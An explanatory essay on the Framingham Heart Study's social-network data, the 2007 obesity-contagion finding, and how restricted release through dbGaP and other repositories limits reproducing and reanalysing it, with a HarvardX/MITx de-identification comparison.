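# Restricted Release of Framingham Heart Study Data and What It Suggests for Sharing AI Safety Evaluation Data

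## What is the Framingham network dataset, and what would it mean to check a result drawn from it?

The Framingham Heart Study began in 1948 to find out which habits and physical traits lead to heart disease, and it has followed residents of Framingham, Massachusetts, and their descendants ever since. More than fifty years after it began, two researchers found, among its administrative papers, a record of who was close to whom. They turned the papers into a dataset called FHS-Net and used it to argue that obesity spreads from person to person. Anyone who wanted to check that argument on the same evidence needed the medical histories of about 12,000 people, many of them from one town.

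The study enrolled participants from three generations. Recruiters worked from the town census and approached two out of every three households, according to *Genetics Analysis Workshop 16 Problem 2* (Cupples, Heard-Costa and colleagues, 2009). By 1953 they had enrolled 5,209 adults out of roughly 10,000 residents of eligible age. They wanted every eligible member of a chosen household, so this Original Cohort included 1,644 married couples as well as siblings, parents and children. In 1971 the study began enrolling an Offspring Cohort of 5,124 people, made up of the first participants' children and those children's spouses. It began enrolling a third generation, of 4,095 people, in 2002. Members of the Original Cohort returned for an examination every two years and members of the Offspring Cohort about every four, including many who had moved away long before.

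### From tracking sheets to a network

Starting in 1971, the study's staff kept a handwritten tracking sheet for each member of the Offspring Cohort, naming people who would know where to find that person for the next examination. The sheets listed parents, spouses, siblings and children, along with home addresses and workplaces. They also included the request "Name a close friend who can find you in case we can't," which Jennifer Couzin quoted in a 2009 news feature for *Science*.

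Nicholas Christakis, a physician and sociologist then at Harvard, and James Fowler, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, had been trying to raise $25 million for a new study of how social ties affect health, but funders were reluctant. Then a member of the Framingham staff showed Christakis the sheets, and he saw that thirty years of the data he wanted already existed on paper.

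His team typed the sheets into a computer and looked for each named person among the study's own participants. Each match gave them a tie between two people whose weight, smoking and blood pressure the study had measured repeatedly. Network researchers call the person whose outcome they are studying the ego, and a person tied to them an alter. All the egos came from the Offspring Cohort, while alters could come from any cohort. The resulting network covered 12,067 people. Christakis and Fowler report in *Social Contagion Theory* that by 2009 it held 53,228 family and social ties, 3,542 of them friendships.

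Their first paper reported different totals, with 38,611 ties and 3,604 friendships. The authors kept developing the dataset, and by 2008 they had added ties between co-workers, for instance. An outsider trying to reproduce the 2007 paper's numbers therefore needs the 2007 version of the dataset.

Friendships are the sparsest ties in the network. Participants generally named one close friend per examination, as O'Malley and Christakis (2011) note in *Longitudinal analysis of large social networks*, and most of those friends had never joined the study. The supplement to Christakis and Fowler's *The Collective Dynamics of Smoking in a Large Social Network* reports that egos (the participants whose ties are being studied) named 4,620 friends at the first examination. Only 26% of those friends were participants, which leaves about 1,200 usable ties. The same egos had 13,726 siblings, of whom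 more than 60% were participants, giving roughly 8,600 ties.

### The 2007 obesity finding

Christakis and Fowler (2007), in *The Spread of Obesity in a Large Social Network over 32 Years*, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, asked whether a person was more likely to become obese when someone close to them did. They counted as obese anyone with a body-mass index of 30 or more. Their main estimates, with 95% confidence intervals (roughly, the range of values that fit the data), were these:

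| Who became obese | Increase in the ego's chance of becoming obese | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| A friend the ego had named | 57% | 6% to 123% |
| A mutual friend (each named the other) | 171% | 59% to 326% |
| A person who named the ego, but whom the ego did not name | no significant association | P = 0.70 |
| A sibling | 40% | 21% to 60% |
| A spouse | 37% | 7% to 73% |
| An immediate neighbour | no association | – |

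The percentages are relative. If an ego's chance of becoming obese between two examinations were 10%, a 57% increase would raise it to about 16%. The interval for friends is wide, as expected with so few friendship ties, and its lower end is close to zero. The interval for siblings is much narrower. Losing some of the data could therefore weaken the friendship result, which made the paper famous, more than the sibling result.

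Behind each row is a logistic regression, a standard method for relating a yes-or-no outcome to several factors at once. For every ego–alter pair and every two successive examinations, t and t+1, the model has this form:

log-odds that the ego is obese at t+1 = a + b₁ (ego obese at t) + b₂ (alter obese at t+1) + b₃ (alter obese at t) + terms for the ego's age, sex and education and for the examination

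The first coefficient, b₁, accounts for whatever makes the ego persistently heavy, such as genes or upbringing. The authors included b₃ to deal with homophily, the tendency of people to choose friends like themselves. If obese people befriend obese people, the alter's earlier weight should already reflect that. They were interested in b₂, which measures how strongly the ego's present weight is associated with the alter's present weight after controlling for both people's earlier weights. To turn b₂ into a percentage, they compared the ego's predicted risk with a non-obese alter and with an obese one, holding everything else at its average. They repeated the calculation with 1,000 random draws of the coefficients to get the interval.

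A positive b₂ could mean that the alter's weight influenced the ego's, or that something affected both people at once, such as a cheap restaurant opening near both their homes. Christakis and Fowler acknowledged both possibilities. The regression cannot distinguish between them by itself, because it compares two people at the same examination, and examinations were about four years apart. They used two further tests to address this problem.

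One test uses the direction of friendship. Elizabeth Gudrais explained it in Harvard Magazine with two imaginary participants, Anna, who names Barbara as a friend, and Barbara, who does not name Anna. A shared cause, like the restaurant, should link their weights equally whichever of them is the ego. Influence could well be stronger on Anna, because she looks up to Barbara, who may hardly think about her. In the data, egos' weight tracked that of friends they had named but showed no significant link to that of people who had only named them.

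The other test uses the distance between homes. The authors sorted pairs of directly tied people into six equal groups, from those living in essentially the same place to those living 471 miles apart on average. If local surroundings were making both people fat, the association should weaken with distance, but it showed no such trend. Immediate neighbours with no other tie showed no association at all. The neighbour result is weaker evidence than the comparison across distances, since only 10% of egos had an immediate neighbour in the study. Critics later disputed how much either test proves.

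### Three ways to check it

Scientists are inconsistent in the words they use for checking a result, and this has confused discussion of this finding. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) reserves "reproducibility" for getting consistent results from the same data, code and methods, and "replicability" for getting them from new data. The Center for Open Science's *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* adds "robustness" for trying other justifiable analyses on the same data, which is more plainly called reanalysis.

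To reproduce the obesity finding, one would take FHS-Net as it stood in 2007, fit the regression above, and check whether the estimate is again 57%, with an interval from 6% to 123%. A match would rule out many coding and arithmetic errors, but it would not show whether the regression was the right one to run.

Reanalysis addresses that second matter by keeping the data and changing the method. *Infectious Disease Modeling of Social Contagion in Networks*, for example, took a model of the kind epidemiologists use for infections, added the possibility that people become obese without catching it from anyone, and applied it to the Framingham network. A more sceptical researcher might keep the original regression and add a term for a shared cause that Christakis and Fowler left out.

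Replication tests the claim on people outside the Framingham study. The economists Ethan Cohen-Cole and Jason Fletcher did this in *Is obesity contagious?* (2008), using the National Longitudinal Study of Adolescent Health, a survey of American school pupils that also asked about friends. They got similar results with the 2007 specification, but the estimated effect shrank when they then applied economists' usual corrections for shared surroundings. Their abstract describes the first step as replicating the 2007 results, while the *Science* feature reported that the pair "tried and failed to replicate" them. Both descriptions are defensible, so it helps to specify the data and analysis each time.

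The three checks also differ in what data an outsider needs. Replication requires none of the original records, only another dataset that includes friendships and weights, and such datasets are rare. But if a replication disagrees with the original result, the reason is unclear. Adolescents in the 1990s may differ from middle-aged people in Massachusetts, or the original authors may have made a mistake. Only reproduction and reanalysis can determine whether there was a mistake, and both require access to the original data.

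In most of social science, nobody checks published results. *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, published in *Nature* in April 2026, examined a random sample of 600 papers from 2009 to 2018. Only 144 of them, or 24%, had data available for checking. Many of the other researchers may have had no better reason than inconvenience for not sharing their data, but the Framingham study had a stronger one.

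### Why the study could not simply post its records

A Framingham file can hold a person's drinking, depression scores, hospital stays and cause of death. Participants let particular researchers collect this information for particular purposes, and they did not all agree to the same uses. When the study supplied data to a genetics workshop, Cupples and colleagues could include health information only from people who had consented to its use by anyone, including companies. That left 7,230 of the more than 14,000 people in the three cohorts, partly because many of the oldest participants had died before they could give DNA and consent.

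Deleting the names would not have been enough to protect participants' identities. About half of the eligible adults in Framingham joined the Original Cohort, so a guess that a given resident of the right age is in the files would be right about half the time. In a national survey, by contrast, someone looking for a neighbour usually has no idea whether the neighbour took part.

With a list of separate people, a data custodian can treat each row on its own by replacing a birth date with a year, dropping the street address, and checking that many other rows now look the same. This is harder with a network, because the pattern of a person's ties also describes that person. The data may include hundreds of women born in 1935 but only one who has four brothers in the study, married twice, and named a friend who named her back. Those ties would still single her out if her age were made less precise.

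In *De-anonymizing Social Networks* (2009), Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed that an attacker can identify people in an anonymous network from the pattern of ties alone. They compared an anonymous map of who followed whom on Twitter with the contacts people listed on the photo-sharing site Flickr, and re-identified a third of the users who verifiably had accounts on both, with an error rate of 12%.

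*An Efficient and Robust Social Network De-anonymization Attack* (2016) gives a small worked example of the method. The attacker has one network with names and one without. Dave and Fred have far more contacts than anyone else, so the attacker can pick them out in both. To find Harry, who knows Dave and Fred, the attacker looks only at their neighbours in the nameless network, scores each by how well its ties match Harry's, and picks the best match. The attacker can then use Harry to help identify his contacts. Each person identified makes the next one easier to find, which does not happen in a list of people with no ties recorded between them.

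With about ten ties per ego, FHS-Net probably gives such an attacker less information than a social media site does. But many of its ties are family ties, which obituaries and wedding notices publish with names. The genetics workshop's files included one family with 301 genotyped members, and a family tree that large would be hard to disguise from anyone who knew the town.

Network data also complicates consent. The tracking sheets name people who never joined the study, and the researchers held some information even on them, such as where they lived and whether they were still alive. When a participant refuses to share their data, the refusal removes every pair that person belonged to, not just one row. The obesity regression uses these pairs, and if one participant in ten refused, independently of the others, 19% of the pairs would be lost.

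The 2007 analysis used the same details that can expose people: who named whom, where they lived, and what happened to them from one examination to the next. In 2009 the study released a restricted version of the network to approved researchers. How much of the analysis could those researchers still check? AI companies hold the tasks, transcripts and scores behind their claims about what their models can or tend to do. Could they open that evaluation data in a similar way so that outside researchers can test the claims?

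## What did Framingham release, and what did it hold back?

The restricted network went into dbGaP, the Database of Genotypes and Phenotypes, where the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) keeps research data too personal to post openly. (A phenotype is an observable trait, such as weight or blood pressure.) Other Framingham records were already there. When NIH (2007) announced a collection of DNA results and clinical data on more than 9,300 participants, it let anyone see the summaries but reserved individual records for approved investigators, who had to promise not to share the data or try to identify the participants.

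FHS-Net followed in 2009. According to *FHS-Net Social Networks*, the European Genome-phenome Archive (EGA) copy of dbGaP's public description, the file lists each tie between an ego and an alter, the kind of relationship, and when it started and ended, across seven rounds of Offspring examinations. It also includes height and weight, blood results, smoking, alcohol use, and tests of depression and cognition.

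An outsider with this file has the main data needed for the obesity regression, but the file differs from the one Christakis and Fowler used. They list four differences in *Social Contagion Theory*, under "Availability of Data and Code". The posted file gives dates to the month rather than the day. It has about 9,000 cases rather than 12,000, and it leaves out relatives who are not genetically related. It excludes people who did not consent to the release of "sensitive information". It also restricts some covariates (the background facts that a regression controls for), such as geographic coordinates.

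### Dates without a calendar

Exact days are risky because wedding notices and obituaries print them next to names, and the network file records when ties began and ended. Suppose 3,000 participants died over thirty years. That is about one death every four days, so the day of death would usually identify one person, while the month would leave about eight people on average. Someone who also knew the dead person's sex and rough age could often narrow the eight to one, so coarsening the dates makes a search slower and less certain but does not prevent it.

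The study also withheld calendar dates. Its investigators picked a random date and kept it confidential. The file gives the timing of each participant's first examination as a number of months from that date, and the timing of later examinations relative to the first.

Take an invented participant, Ruth, who named an equally invented friend, Paul. Suppose the secret date falls in March 1958.

| Event | True month (hidden) | What the file shows |
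|---|---|---|
| Ruth's first examination | September 1972 | 174 months after the secret date |
| A later examination of Ruth | May 1984 | 140 months after her first |
| Paul's first examination | January 1974 | 190 months after the secret date |
| A later examination of Paul | February 1984 | 121 months after his first |

Ruth's numbers add up to 314 months and Paul's to 311, so Paul's visit came about three months before Ruth's. Because the days were removed, the real gap could be anywhere from two to four months. If Paul was already obese at his visit and Ruth had become obese by hers, a researcher can tell which observation came first without knowing that either took place in 1984.

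This works because everyone's visits are counted from the same secret date. Many medical datasets instead count from a separate starting point for each person, usually that person's first visit. That is enough for studying patients separately, but researchers studying influence between friends also need the order of events. With separate starting points, they would know only that Ruth came back after 140 months and Paul after 121, not whose visit came first.

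The scheme removes any connection to events outside the file. For example, a critic who blames a new restaurant for two friends' weight cannot compare its opening date with the dates of their examinations.

The secret date is also fairly easy to estimate. It is public knowledge that the Offspring Cohort's examinations began in 1971, and *Tracking Consent Options at the Framingham Study* (Splansky, 2013) reproduces the cohort's first consent form, which has the printed date 9-71. The Offspring member with the lowest number in the file probably came in soon after that, so counting back from there would give the secret date to within a few months. A neighbour who recognised Ruth's row and remembered when she first went to the clinic could find the date with one subtraction, and then work out the calendar month of every examination in the file. The scheme protects participants from a researcher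 who comes across a familiar-looking date by accident. Against someone determined to identify them, participants depend more on the promises that researchers sign.

### People left out

It is less clear why the study removed relatives who are not genetically related. Taken literally, the phrase covers stepchildren, adopted children, in-laws and spouses, including the marriage ties used for the 37% estimate for spouses. One plausible purpose is to spare families unwanted news about parentage. Since dbGaP also holds DNA results for thousands of Framingham participants, a researcher with both files could compare the recorded family ties with those the DNA implies, and discover an adoption or that a recorded father is not the biological one. The terms for Framingham's genome data forbid that kind of inquiry. But this purpose would not explain removing spouses, who are not expected to be genetically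 related.

Excluding people who did not consent has a clearer purpose, which is to keep the study's promises to participants. The 1971 consent form was a single short paragraph in which participants agreed to be examined and to let the staff collect medical information from relatives, doctors and hospitals "for the purposes of this study". It did not mention sharing anything with outsiders.

By the eighth Offspring examination, in 2005–2008, the consent form had a separate box for each kind of use. According to Splansky, all 2,980 people agreed to the examinations themselves, but 240 (8.1%) refused to let researchers from private companies use their DNA and genetic data. Only ten refused the use closest to "sensitive information", which was genetic studies of reproductive and mental health conditions "such as alcohol use and depressive symptoms".

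If refusals on sensitive topics were that rare, they can explain very little of the drop from 12,000 cases to 9,000. People the study was never able to ask may explain more. More than 2,100 of the Offspring Cohort's 5,124 original members did not answer the 2005–2008 form. Some will have answered another form, since the study had coded 71,089 consent documents by 2009, but others had died or stopped coming. Those who had died or stopped coming probably differed from the people who stayed, especially in their health.

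Consent also determines who may use the records that remain. dbGaP sorts participants into consent groups according to the permissions they gave, and applicants request the groups whose terms fit their project. *Request Datasets*, from the large genome-sequencing programme TOPMed, lists two consent groups for Framingham's genome data. Both allow health and medical research, but one is open only to not-for-profit organisations. A university can therefore request both groups, but a drug company cannot request the not-for-profit one.

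For both groups, researchers also may not use family trees or DNA to identify people or families. They may not study outcomes unrelated to health or topics that "could be considered as stigmatizing an individual or group". That last rule leaves a lot to the judgement of whoever applies it, because obesity, drinking and depression could all qualify.

TOPMed also lists a ban on "phenotype-only" analyses, which leave out genes and other molecular measurements. The obesity regression is one of these. FHS-Net is a separate study within dbGaP, so the genome data's terms do not automatically apply to it, but a similar rule would make FHS-Net useless for checking the 2007 paper. TOPMed refers people with phenotype-only projects to another repository, BioLINCC, whose Framingham data include the weights but, according to EGA's *Framingham Heart Study-Cohort (FHS-Cohort)*, no genetic family tree.

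### Home locations

The study collects Social Security numbers, mailing addresses and geocodes, according to HHS, the US health department. The coordinates of a home reveal its address, and property records or an old phone book can link that address to a name. Restricting the coordinates protects everyone in the household, including people who never joined the study.

Christakis and Fowler needed locations to test whether the association between friends' weights faded with distance. One compromise would be to release only the distance between the homes of two connected people. That is safer than releasing coordinates, but someone who knows how far a home is from three known homes can normally find it on a map.

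In December 2025, NIH (2025) moved in the same direction by proposing that all research it supports should control access to personal health data and to any location precise to within 1,000 metres. It took comments on the draft until 18 March 2026. Approved researchers could still receive precise locations under the draft. Framingham was stricter, because it restricted coordinates even within a file that only approved researchers could open.

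### Five levels of access

Even after all these changes, the study could not treat the file as safe to post. In 2009, the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), the part of NIH that funds Framingham, described its own restricted datasets as "not anonymous". It had removed or altered dates, study sites and extreme values, but someone might still combine the data with public information and identify a participant. So it gave the data only to investigators who accepted its rules. Several sets of rules now govern access to Framingham's data, and outsiders can have five levels of access.

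| Level | What an outsider gets | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Public dbGaP pages | Study design, lists of variables, summaries | Nobody; the pages are open |
| dbGaP application | The restricted FHS-Net, person by person | An NIH committee |
| BioLINCC application | Examination results and later illnesses, without the family tree | NHLBI |
| Application to the Framingham study | Data that neither repository offers | The study's own committees |
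| Collaboration with Christakis and Fowler | Work on the authors' secure servers | The authors |

Further down the table, outsiders can get closer to the original records, but the people who decide on their requests also have a greater stake in the decision.

The National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI), which runs dbGaP, redesigned the database's public pages in September 2026. NCBI's *dbGaP Modernization Update* (2026) explains that visitors can search studies by variable or consent group and read about a study's design and files before they apply for access. A sceptic can use summaries to check whether the average weight at an examination looks right, but needs linked individual records to check whether friends gained weight together. Even summaries can put privacy at risk, because a 2008 demonstration showed that people can be traced in pooled genetic data.

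Requests for individual records in dbGaP go to an NIH Data Access Committee. The committee has the final say, not the Framingham investigators or Christakis and Fowler, which matters to anyone who hopes to prove them wrong. NIH's September 2025 standards for controlled-access repositories likewise require federal employees to review each request in advance and authorise access (NIH, 2025).

The applicant's own institution must also approve the request. Since January 2025, NIH has required users to keep dbGaP data on computers that meet NIST SP 800-171, a US government standard for protecting sensitive information on outside systems. At Fowler's university, UCSD, the research contracts office tells researchers on the request form, *NIH/NCBI dbGaP Data Access Requests*, that it cannot approve a request until their systems comply. A well-funded medical school probably has such a system already,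 but a statistician in a small department may not. NIH has also restricted the use of controlled-access data for generative AI models, according to the University of Pittsburgh's guidance for its researchers.

Since 4 April 2025, NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) has barred institutions in China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela from the agency's controlled-access repositories, regardless of a project's merits. NIH cites national security directives about Americans' sensitive data. In 2007 it had described the Framingham collection as "freely available to researchers worldwide".

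**BioLINCC**, NHLBI's own repository, has the most detailed public rules. It charges nothing for data and says it can complete a request in as little as a week. After NHLBI approves the project, the lead researcher and an official of the researcher's institution sign a twelve-month agreement. When it ends, they must renew it or attest that they have deleted every copy of the data. Collaborators at other institutions have to make their own request.

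BioLINCC also requires an ethics review for Framingham data, whereas for most of its studies it accepts a letter confirming that a project is exempt. Ethics boards at US universities sort projects by risk. The full board meets to review some, one or a few members give others an expedited review, and many projects that use only de-identified data are exempt from both. The catalogue entry for the second generation, BioLINCC's *Framingham Heart Study (FHS) Offspring (OS) and OMNI 1 Cohorts*, requires full or expedited review and rules out waivers and exemptions. It also restricts commercial use, with "tiered" consent for investigators from companies.

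These rules make it hard for people without an institution to apply. Applicants cannot register with a free email account or sign on their institution's behalf, and those without an ethics board may have to pay an independent one. Once researchers are approved, BioLINCC lets them add covariates or change their general analytic approach without a new review, as long as their aims stay the same. They need fresh approval to study a different outcome, such as smoking instead of obesity.

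BioLINCC warns that its files may not match published results, because studies correct their data over time and some participants never consented to future use. It generally cannot supply data that a study redacted, and it suggests that people who need that data try collaborating with the original investigators.

The Framingham Heart Study itself accepts proposals from outsiders who need something that neither repository has. Its committees take a few weeks to decide. Applicants need approval from their own ethics board, which must agree, without exception, to share oversight with the study. They also pay for the data transfer and sign an agreement whose wording they cannot change. If they break it, participants, participants' families, Boston University or the US government may take legal action. The study repeatedly instructs applicants to check with the Framingham team they are working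 with, so those without a partner inside the study start at a disadvantage.

Researchers approved at this level may not receive the whole dataset either. Splansky's account of the process in 2013 ends with "individual exclusions", in which the study leaves out people whose consent history does not cover the project.

Christakis and Fowler also describe an arrangement in which collaborators work with the data on the authors' own secure machines. Because the data don't have to leave those machines, there is less reason to coarsen dates or remove coordinates first. But the authors choose their collaborators, so a researcher who suspects they made a mistake would need their permission to look for it.

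## How did the restrictions change the results?

After the 2009 release, Christakis and Fowler re-ran some of their analyses on the restricted file. They report that "many – but not all" of their results held up, and they single out the loss of exact dates. Some analyses required more precise timing than the round of examinations an event belonged to. In many of those, having only the month of an event significantly reduced statistical power, the chance that a study will detect an effect that really exists.

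They do not appear to have published a table showing which analyses they re-ran, which results failed, or how far any estimate moved. Outsiders therefore do not know whether the 57% figure for friends survived, or what "survive" means here. The estimate could have stayed at 57% while its confidence interval widened to include zero, which would suggest only that the restricted file was too small. Or it could have fallen to 5%, which would suggest that the result had depended on the people or details the study withheld.

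A table would also help with later disagreements. The statistician Andrew Gelman's blog post *Here’s a useful response by Christakis to criticisms of the contagion-of-obesity claims* (2024) reproduces a comment in which Christakis points out that the dbGaP version is not the one behind the 2007 paper. He wrote that this explains "at times" why other analyses have reached slightly different conclusions. That is plausible but hard to verify in any particular case. Suppose a critic fits the 2007 regression to the restricted file and finds no association. If Christakis and Fowler also found none in that file, the restrictions explain the critic's result. If they found 57%, somebody has made a mistake. Without their figures, the critic can't tell whether the result comes from the restrictions or from a mistake.

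We can still work out roughly what each restriction would do. Some restrictions make an estimate less precise, so its interval widens around the same value. Others bias the estimate, pushing it systematically up or down, and a larger sample does not remove that bias. Some remove a fact that a test depends on, so nobody can run the test.

### Coarser dates

Suppose two events happen ten days apart, and every month has 30 days. They fall in different months only if the first event happens in the last ten days of its month, which is one time in three. Otherwise the file shows the same month for both, and a researcher can't tell which came first. The order is visible one time in 30 when the gap is one day, and always when the gap is 30 days or more.

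The harm to the results depends on how the researcher handles the pairs with no visible order. A study might compare pairs in which the friend changed first with pairs in which the ego changed first, with the two changes always ten days apart. If the researcher drops the unclear pairs, a third of the data remains. The estimate is still right on average, but its standard error (the usual measure of its imprecision) grows by a factor of √3, or about 1.7.

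If the researcher guesses the order instead, half of those guesses will be wrong, so a third of all the pairs end up in the wrong group. The sample looks as large as before, but the measured difference between the groups shrinks to a third of its true size, since 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3.

Most of the Framingham work did not depend on gaps of ten days. The obesity regression compares one examination with the next, about four years later, and needs only the examination number. Coarse dates could affect it slightly, for instance if a friendship ended in the same month as an examination and the researcher had to decide whether it still counted. With 48 months between examinations, that would happen to about one in 48 of the friendships that ended, so coarse dates alone are unlikely to have overturned the 2007 result.

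Other methods avoid the problem. *Statistical Tests for Contagion in Observational Social Network Studies* (2012) describes a test of whether something other than influence could explain the pattern of obesity among Framingham friends. The test uses four rounds of examinations, and the date a friendship began "is not a factor".

The happiness findings are more sensitive to the use of month-level dates. According to Harvard Magazine (2010), participants were 45% more likely to report being happy if a friend had become happy within the previous six months. With only month-level dates, a researcher repeating that analysis could not tell whose examination came first if both fell in the same month. If the file put the examinations six months apart, the real gap could be anywhere from five to seven months, so it might exceed the six-month limit.

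If the gaps are evenly spread, each problem affects about one in twelve of the pairs that belong in the analysis. Dropping all the affected pairs would widen the confidence interval by about 10%. This loss is modest, so the larger losses that Christakis and Fowler describe probably came from analyses with shorter time windows, or from results that were already only just significant.

### Missing people

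The restricted file has about 75% of the original cases. If the study had removed people at random, the chance of keeping both people in a tie would be 0.75 × 0.75, so about 56% of ties would remain. Standard errors are inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so they would be about a third larger (1/√0.5625 ≈ 1.33).

The next table applies that widening to the 2007 estimates. It leaves each estimate unchanged and widens its interval by a third on a logarithmic scale, the usual scale for ratios.

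| Who became obese | Published increase in the ego's risk | Published interval | Interval with 56% of the ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| A friend the ego had named | 57% | 6% to 123% | −7% to 151% |
| A mutual friend | 171% | 59% to 326% | 33% to 395% |
| A sibling | 40% | 21% to 60% | 15% to 67% |
| A spouse | 37% | 7% to 73% | −1% to 87% |

On these figures, the intervals for siblings and mutual friends would still exclude zero, but the interval for the headline result, for friends, would include it. The original interval for friends excluded zero so narrowly that losing 13% of people at random would have been enough to change this. This would not be evidence against contagion, because the best estimate would still be 57%.

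This is an illustration, not a reconstruction of what happened. In practice the estimates would also have moved by chance, and the square-root rule is only approximate because the same people appear in several pairs. More importantly, the study left out relatives who are not genetically related, rather than removing people at random. If most of the missing cases were step-relatives and in-laws who had no friends in the study, nearly all the friendships would have stayed in the data. If the exclusion also covered husbands and wives, nobody could re-estimate the spouse result from the file.

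Removing people does more damage to claims about longer chains. As Christakis notes in his 2024 comment, the 2007 paper also reported an association up to three degrees of separation, between a person and a friend's friend's friend. Such a chain involves four people, so if 75% of people were kept at random, only 32% of those chains would remain intact. Some pairs would still be connected by a longer route and would appear in the file as four or five steps apart instead of three. This would bias the results as well as make them less precise, because an association at three steps would show up partly at greater distances.

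Consent rules can also remove ties between people who are both still in the released data. In *Testing for Network and Spatial Autocorrelation*, Lee and Ogburn (2017) used the Framingham data from dbGaP for the fifth Offspring examination (1991–1995). The data came in separate sets for people with and without a "non-profit use" consent, and each set had its own network. Lee and Ogburn used only the non-profit group, which had 1,033 people and 690 ties.

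A researcher who can access only one consent group loses everyone in the other group and all ties between the two. Splitting a network at random into equal halves breaks half of its ties, even if nobody has refused consent.

A larger Framingham sample gives some idea of how the number of ties grows with sample size. *Network-Constrained Matching and Randomization-Based Inference for Causal Effects* (2026) uses 2,347 participants with 3,817 ties of all types, which is 2.3 times as many people as Lee and Ogburn had and 5.5 times as many ties. Under random sampling, ties would grow with the square of the number of people, so one would expect 5.2 times as many. The close match may be partly luck, since the two papers may have counted ties differently.

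### Consent and selection bias

A smaller random sample makes an estimate less precise but does not bias it. However, people who consent, or who live long enough to be asked, are not a random sample. If they differ from the people left out in a way that changes the estimate, the result is selection bias.

A difference between people who consented and people who refused does not bias every estimate. If heavier people are less likely to consent, the average weight in the released file will be too low. But the obesity paper estimated an association between two people's weights, and that estimate can still be unbiased.

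In an invented sample of 2,000 egos, half have a friend who became obese and half have a friend who did not. In the first group, 16% of egos became obese, compared with 10% in the second, so a friend's obesity is associated with a 60% higher risk. The table shows what happens when different egos drop out.

| Who is missing | Egos who became obese, if the friend did | Egos who became obese, if the friend did not | Apparent increase in risk |
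|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 160 of 1,000 | 100 of 1,000 | 60% |
| Half of all egos, at random | 80 of 500 | 50 of 500 | 60% |
| Half of the egos who became obese | 80 of 920 | 50 of 950 | 65% |
| Half of the egos who became obese along with their friend | 80 of 920 | 100 of 1,000 | −13% |

When half of the obese egos are missing, the measured risk of obesity falls sharply in both groups, but the comparison between the groups hardly changes. It shifts slightly, from 60% to 65%, because the result is expressed as a ratio of risks. Logistic regression uses odds, the number of egos who became obese divided by the number who did not. The odds ratio is 1.71 whether or not those egos are missing. It also stays the same if heavier friends refuse more often, as long as each person decides independently.

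The last row is different because dropping out depends on what happened to both people together. In the released data, having a friend become obese appears to protect the ego slightly, but in the full data it goes with a higher risk. This could happen if two friends gained weight together and both became reluctant to share their records, or if both died young. The estimate could instead be too high if friends who gained weight together were especially likely to keep attending, perhaps because their doctors had urged them to.

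Another possibility is that influence between friends really is stronger among people who stayed with the study for decades than among those who left. The estimate from the restricted file would then be correct for the people in it but too high for the original cohort.

An outsider can't tell which of these situations applies, because the released file doesn't include the weights of the people missing from it. The study's investigators have those records, so they could compare the two groups and publish the differences without releasing anyone's individual data.

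### Missing locations

The 2007 regression did not include home locations, so an outsider can estimate the association between friends' weights without them. But without coordinates or distances calculated from them, an outsider cannot repeat the original test of whether that association fades with distance, even with a larger sample.

The test based on the direction of friendship is still possible because, according to EGA, the file records whose perspective each tie is from. But this test divides an already small number of friendships into even smaller groups, so missing people weaken it more than they weaken most tests.

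Locations mattered even more in the authors' work on emotions. They found associations in happiness, loneliness and depression only among friends and siblings who lived within a few miles of each other. This could mean that moods spread through face-to-face contact, or that something in the neighbourhood affected everyone's mood. To separate these explanations, they compared next-door neighbours with people who lived within 100 metres on the same block. The association was significant only for next-door neighbours, although there were many more pairs on the same block. Researchers couldn't repeat this comparison with a file that gave only each person's town, or even postcode.

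Christakis and other colleagues also used the Framingham data to study whether people who lived closer to fast-food outlets weighed more, and they found no effect. This is direct evidence on whether a new restaurant could cause two friends to gain weight at the same time, but a sceptic who has only the restricted file can't check it.

Missing locations can also leave an existing bias in place. If neighbourhoods affect weight and friends tend to live near each other, a regression that leaves out neighbourhoods will attribute some of their effect to friends. The original regression left locations out, and the restricted file doesn't include them, so a critic can't add them to see how much the 57% changes.

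### The HarvardX and MITx course data

In May 2014 a team from Harvard and MIT released de-identified data on 16 courses from HarvardX and MITx, the universities' online teaching programmes. The team had already published a report on the same courses. Unlike Christakis and Fowler, the team printed the results from the original and de-identified data side by side.

Each of the 841,687 rows described one person's registration for one course. US student privacy law protects any combination of details that would let a reasonable person in the school community identify a student. To comply, the team used a standard called k-anonymity with k set at five, so every person in the dataset had to match at least four others on the facts an outsider might know.

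The team decided that an outsider might know a student's country, sex, age, level of education and courses. They added the student's number of forum posts, because anyone could count those in the archived course forums. If only one student came from Latvia, the team could change her country to "Europe", blank it out, or delete her row.

The team made two versions. For the first, which relied more on coarsening, they grouped birth years in pairs and forum post counts above ten into bands of five, then deleted any rows that still stood out. For the second, which relied more on deletion, they replaced countries that had fewer than 5,000 rows with their continent or region and cut times down to dates, but left ages and forum post counts exact, so they had to delete more rows.

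| | Original | Mostly coarsened | Mostly deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registrations removed | – | 18% | 24% |
| Share that earned a certificate | 5.1% | 2.9% | 2.8% |
| Women | 29% | 26% | 26% |
| Bachelor's degree or higher | 63% | 63% | 63% |
| Median recorded actions, most engaged students | 3,645 | 2,194 | 2,052 |
| Correlation of grade with days active | 0.800 | 0.750 | 0.745 |
| Correlation of forum posts with recorded actions | 0.287 | 0.117 | 0.194 |

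The "most engaged students" are those who opened at least half of a course's chapters or earned a certificate.

De-identification barely changed the share of students with a bachelor's degree, but it cut the share who earned a certificate by nearly half. People were arguing at the time about how few students finished online courses, and a completion rate calculated from the de-identified data would have made the courses look much worse than they were.

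The forum posts caused much of this. Only 8% of students posted anything, and they tended to be active in other ways too. A student with 37 posts was easy to single out, so the privacy rule was likely to remove that student's row. The percentages imply that both versions lost more than half of the students who earned certificates, but less than a quarter of all registrations. The privacy rule created selection bias without any refusals, by removing the students whose behaviour mattered most to the result.

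The share of registrations lost also varied by course. Harvard's computing course CS50x lost only 4% in one version and 6% in the other, because the team had no forum data for it. The smallest course, MIT's 2.01x, lost 44% and 54%. Students in a small course are less likely to have four lookalikes.

Every correlation the team checked survived in the sense that it kept its direction and stayed statistically significant, but the one between forum posts and recorded actions fell by more than half in the mostly coarsened version. Christakis and Fowler stated that many results survived, but those results could have changed by as much.

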